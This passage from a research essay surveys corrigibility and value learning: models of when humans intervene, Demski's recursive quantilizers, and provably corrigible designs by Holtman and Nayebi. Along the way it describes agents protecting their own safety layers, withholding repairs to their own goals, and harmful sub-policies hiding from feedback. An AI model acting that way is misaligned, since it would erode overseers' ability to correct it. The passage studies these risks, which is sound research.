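*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against data from eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs. Progress had typically stalled or reversed in the steps before people took over, but the robot's current action was about equally good whether or not they stepped in. Their corrections were also worse than many methods assume. After a typical correcting action, finishing the task with perfect play would have taken about 3.2 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations.

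In their replacement model, people take over with one probability if progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. On held-out data, 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted were real, and it predicted 61% of those that occurred. The figures for a rule based on the quality of the current action were 11% and 45%. The researchers describe both their tuning data and their test data as held-out, so the comparison may favor the new model. When simulated people followed the new model, six learning methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people.

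Most of the takeovers the model predicts are still false alarms, so a value learner could draw only weak conclusions from any one of them. The model also measures progress with a value function that the researchers trained on the known reward. A value learner doesn't know the reward, so it would have to measure progress separately under each candidate reward.

Earlier researchers had specified an intervention model in advance, and Teegavarapu and colleagues in effect edited it. But they did so by looking at the data from outside the robot. A robot restricted to the earlier model would have had no hypothesis about stalled progress, and would have had to treat many of the takeovers as noise.

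### Several intervention models at once

Designers could instead give the robot several intervention models, each with a probability, much as it could infer people's reliability along with their wishes. Evidence then shifts probability between the models, so a wrong first guess can be corrected. The designers still have to choose the list of models, the starting probabilities and the update rule. That is more to fix in advance than a single number, but an error in any one part matters less.

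Suppose the robot keeps working fast on evenings when a baby is asleep, though everyone agrees that the owner wants quiet then. In one model, the owner is impatient and edits the robot with probability 0.3 after any bad evening. In another, the owner is patient and edits it with probability 0.05 after each of the first two bad evenings and 0.6 after the third. The owner edits the robot only after the third bad evening. This sequence has a probability of about 0.15 under the impatient model and 0.54 under the patient one, so it multiplies the odds of patience by about 3.7.

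If the robot started with odds of 1:99 against patience, it would need four such episodes to favour patience. Owners could in principle provide that much evidence, but they may edit the learner only once or twice, while they choose between fast and quiet every day. Starting probabilities for intervention models will therefore matter for much longer than those for ordinary behaviour.

This example also depends on everyone agreeing about what the owner wants. Otherwise, the robot may have to compare two models. In one, owners reset the prior because they want quiet. In the other, owners want speed but reset it just as often because a neighbour has complained. If the robot has no information about the complaint, both models fit every possible log equally well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and it is no easier to solve with edits than with ordinary choices. The log also can't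 lead the robot to a model that the designers left off the list.

### Noticing that no model explains an edit

A robot might at least detect when its list is incomplete. Milli's burn-in test and Bobu's confidence estimate do something like this for orders and pushes. With edits, the robot needs something to compare a low probability with, because a settings page may allow hundreds of edits, and any particular one is unlikely even if the list is complete.

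Suppose the designers again reserve 1% of the prior for "something else", but this time it makes predictions: 200 possible edits are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.005. The owner then makes an edit that has a probability of only 0.0001 under each of the robot's ordinary hypotheses. The edit is 50 times as likely under "something else", so the probability of "something else" rises from 0.01 to 0.34. A second such edit raises it to 0.96.

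The robot is now nearly sure that its hypotheses are missing something, but this doesn't change what it does. The "something else" hypothesis contains no information about which actions are good, so the robot can only compare actions using its ordinary hypotheses. If those still favour speed by 0.69 to 0.31, it works fast.

The discovery changes what the robot does only if designers say how it should act when it can't explain people. They might assume that an edit the robot can't explain is right 70% of the time. If the edit calls for quiet work, complying is then better once "something else" has a probability above about 0.49. The robot refuses after the first strange edit and complies after the second.

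The 70% is itself a modest intervention model, covering how often people are right when the robot doesn't understand them but not why they act. Designers could also have the robot stop and ask, which assumes only that asking is little trouble. Either rule is easier to write than a full account of people's motives, but both are weak when an intruder's edits are as hard to explain as those of an owner with an unusual wish. A robot with the 70% rule would obey the intruder as well as the owner.

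Like the burn-in test, this one also misses a wrong hypothesis that happens to predict what the owner does.

### Learning at every level

Each solution so far leaves a top layer that is not itself learned. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) asks whether a machine could learn at every layer at once. By normativity he means correct behaviour, or what one should do, and his main example is language. Fluent speakers recognise most mistakes and can state some of the rules, but no rulebook, body of text or speaker is always right. Children still learn to speak well, and some become better speakers than their teachers.

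Demski concludes that a learner shouldn't treat any kind of feedback as perfect. People should be able to say how strong a piece of evidence is without specifying the final probability, so that later evidence can outweigh it. The learner should also be able to reinterpret feedback. It might discover that someone's judgments are worse just before lunch, or that when people call something "weird" they sometimes mean unusual and sometimes bad. The learner could then consider several possible meanings for an owner's edit and revise its view of which one the owner intended.

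Demski also argues that there is no perfect loss function, meaning no measure of error that designers should be happy for a machine to minimise without limit. If they can't write down human values, they can have the machine learn them, but then they have to specify how it learns. They can have it learn how to learn, but that also needs a specification, and so on without end. He thinks each step helps, because people can supply a useful approximate loss function and useful feedback at every level. But an imperfect loss function one level up can still cause big problems.

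People also need to give feedback on how a machine reaches its answers. Edits to a prior, a human model or an update rule are feedback of this kind. Demski wants such feedback to apply to the whole process, including whatever part receives the feedback. His follow-up essay, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, explains why a separate supervising layer isn't enough. If the machine uses hypotheses in an upper layer to evaluate those in a lower one, nobody can give feedback about the upper layer, and its hypotheses may be just as bad.

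Deleting bad hypotheses by hand doesn't solve this either. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to a sensible human model, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two models that share the same mistake. If an engineer deletes the one at 0.3, the robot learns nothing about the mistake, and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the other faulty model from 0.20 to 0.29. Demski therefore wants learners to generalise from such feedback and treat similar hypotheses as less likely.

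There are endlessly many levels, so people can comment directly on only a few. The learner therefore has to apply what it learns about bad reasoning at one level to others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level, though Demski agrees that it isn't enough alone.

### Recursive quantilizers

As a proof of concept, Demski sketches a design based on quantilizers. A quantilizer looks for a good option rather than the best one, because the best-scoring option may exploit an error in the scores. It scores options with a value function and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a "safe" distribution, which rarely produces catastrophic options.

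Suppose one option in a million from the safe distribution is catastrophic, and q is 1%. Even if the value function wrongly ranks every catastrophe at the top, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 10,000 tries. So it can tolerate a bad value function, but someone still has to supply all three ingredients. Demski's design learns them in the following way:

1. It packs an output, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction into a single bundle.
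2. It draws three bundles. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
3. It quantilizes with these ingredients. The option it picks is itself a new bundle.
4. It repeats this in layers, so that each bundle comes from three bundles in the layer before. Ten layers need 59,049 bundles at the start.
5. It continues until another layer makes no difference to how often each kind of bundle appears. Demski calls the result a stationary distribution.
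6. It draws a bundle from this distribution and gives the user the output inside it.

At a stationary distribution, the endless levels become one, because the same population of bundles supplies the outputs, the standards for judging them, and the standards for judging those standards.

There are many stationary distributions, and some would be useless or dangerous. The learner therefore keeps probabilities over the possible starting populations, each of which leads to a final one. Suppose it considers two starting populations equally likely, and the first produces a bad output 30% of the time while the second produces it 5% of the time. In a simple version, a person's objection to that output multiplies their probabilities by 0.70 and 0.95. After rescaling, the first has a probability of 0.42 and the second 0.58.

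People can also give feedback about a value function, a safe distribution or the way the system scores either of them, and the learner treats all of this feedback as evidence about starting populations. Value functions can also inspect the code of other bundles and give lower scores to suspicious ones. Demski acknowledges that the calculation takes a huge amount of computation, since the learner has to run a very large number of layers many times to evaluate each starting population.

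### Where the fixed part returns

Demski considers the design's most serious failing to be that it can't reinterpret feedback. Someone has to decide how a comment such as "this output is bad" changes the probabilities of bundles, and the design never revises that decision. Even if the system gets better at learning values, it doesn't change how it responds to the next piece of feedback about them. This rule for turning feedback into beliefs serves as an intervention model, so the design removes the fixed layer almost everywhere but keeps it for interpreting edits, where it would need to be removed.

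Demski also worries that the starting population might consist mainly of harmful bundles that select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs. The harmful bundles would then be absent from the final population, so feedback on that population couldn't reach them. People could penalise them directly in the starting population, but nothing selected those bundles, so the learner couldn't generalise the penalty to whatever produces such bundles. As a fix, he suggests assigning probabilities to stationary distributions directly. He calls this "annoyingly non-constructive", because nobody knows how to find those distributions without first running code that may be harmful.

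In the discussion below the essay, one commenter proposes starting from the assumption that a person is trying to communicate. The machine could even treat its own source code as a message from its designers, who presumably chose it because they expected it to work. It might then recognise an error in the code as an error. This comes close to interpreting the learner's whole design as an edit. Demski objects that the proposal hard-codes one model of communication, which the machine may never get beyond. The commenter largely agrees, and says there is essentially no theory showing that the machine could get beyond it.

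Jérémy, Shimi and Collman (2021), in a review of *Learning Normativity*, raise similar doubts about stopping the regress. They argue that learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, because the learner can't fully trust the feedback it uses for that either. Collapsing all the levels into one works only if there is a finite amount to learn from them, rather than ever more relevant lessons at higher levels. A level that judges itself would depend heavily on its starting prior, and different self-examining machines might not reach the same conclusions. The reviewers don't count this against the essay, which they see as a research agenda that describes open problems.

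They also question the language example, because journalism and fiction have conflicting norms and there may be no single correct usage to learn. The same could be true of a household whose members want different things, in which case no edit would be simply right.

In his follow-up, Demski concedes that "We can't avoid all assumptions" and aims to ensure that architectural mistakes don't lock anything in. That is, he accepts that designers must specify something in advance, but wants all of it to remain open to change. One reader suggests a component that reads a log of the machine's thoughts, judges them and modifies the machine, occasionally including the component itself. The reader worries that the component might accidentally remove its own ability to make further good changes, but thinks this is manageable.

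Demski sees a deeper difficulty, which is that each hypothesis would also include standards for evaluating hypotheses, so the machine's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on how confident in it the machine already was. An observation would directly change its confidence in some hypotheses, and their standards would then raise or lower its confidence in others. He suspects that this has to violate Bayes' rule, and says it is unclear how it should work. If he is right, a learner that was fully open to correction couldn't treat every change to itself as ordinary evidence. Full openness to correction could still be a coherent aim, but nobody has yet described a learner that achieves it.

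### Fixing a rule instead of a model of motives

Designers could keep one part of the system fixed and make it simple enough to check. Carey's hard-coded shutdown rule is an example, since a robot that always stops on command doesn't need a model of why people give the command. A similar module for edits would confirm that an authorised person made the change, record it and apply it. The learner could then interpret the record with whatever intervention model it had, and a mistake in that model wouldn't block the edit.

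Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designs a safety layer that lets authorised people change an agent's goals, and proves that it works in a large set of simulated worlds without hostile forces. Agents with this layer also acquire an incentive to protect key parts of it. This is useful against accidents and intruders, but it could make the layer harder to repair. A designer who specifies a module may therefore end up with an agent that protects it, without having decided that it should.

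Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five separate terms. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. waiting for human approval before it acts
2. keeping the off switch available
3. saying only true things
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing its ordinary task well

The weights make the ranking strict. Suppose ordinary task scores lie between −1 and 1, and the five weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 on the first term and acting without it scores −1, so with a weight of 10, waiting earns 20 more points on that term. By the paper's formula, truthfulness, caution and the task can together favor acting by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points. The agent therefore waits, however confident it is about what people want.

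This result doesn't depend on how rational people are or on what each side can see, so it avoids the problem in Neth's version of the off-switch game, where a small chance of a misleading answer makes the robot go ahead without asking. Nayebi extends the result to repeated decisions and to agents that create copies of themselves, if the copies inherit the same five terms.

The assumption about people is also needed to show that deference benefits them. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the conditions for accepting correction and still make people worse off on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume two of Carey and Everitt's conditions: that people are vigilant and that shutting down does no harm on average. An owner who approves every edit without understanding it isn't vigilant, but the robot would still defer to every edit, including the bad ones.

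Nayebi also builds in some protection. One component of the fourth term penalises the agent for changing its own five terms or their weights, or for getting people to change them. The penalty compares the result of the agent's action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent seems to have no reason to stop an edit that people would have made anyway. But an agent that noticed a mistake in its own terms would have a reason not to suggest a repair. This is a drawback because the agent may be the first to encounter the mistake.

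In practice, developers would have to train a machine to recognise truthfulness or irreversible harm, and it would make errors. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the chance of failure that grows in proportion to these errors and to mistakes in planning. The extended version of the paper describes learning the terms accurately as the main remaining challenge. People would then need a way to correct what the machine had learned about truthfulness, so some of the original problem returns in a narrower form.

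Checking an edited agent is also hard. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever break the conditions. Designers can efficiently check a limited number of future steps, which would be a sensible test before they edit the fixed rules themselves, but it wouldn't show that the edited agent stays correctable forever.

A fixed rule for deference therefore lets people make an edit even if the robot misunderstands it, while a changeable intervention model lets the robot learn from the edit. Keeping the two separate seems better than using one model for both, because a robot that misunderstands an edit then loses information but people keep control. This works only if authorised people can also change the rule, and neither Holtman nor Nayebi sets out to make that easy.

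### Does a guarantee need a fixed human policy?

A guarantee could also constrain what people do, so that the robot needs no model of why they do it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) takes this approach. It studies a person and an assistant who play the same short game many times. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward.

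The researchers compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. A policy specifies what the person does for each preference, or what the assistant does after each action. Finding the best pair is computationally too hard, so they aim for about 63% of its reward, and prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average shortfall from this target shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

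The person's policy can change as the game goes on, as long as it changes rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. But the theorem does fix how the person chooses a policy. In each round, the person runs a specified algorithm on all their past preferences, works out a good pair of policies and plays their own half. Few owners of household robots will follow this procedure when they press a button.

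The assistant needs only a separate simple learner for each action the person can take. Each learner tracks which response has earned the most reward. The assistant has no model of the person or of interventions that someone might later have to correct. Designers can use any learning algorithm that keeps up with changes well enough.

But the assistant needs no model of people only because it sees the reward after every round. A value learner has to infer the reward from behaviour, so it needs such a model. The proof also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, though preferences may differ from round to round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds, as when an owner grows used to a quiet robot and starts to prefer it.
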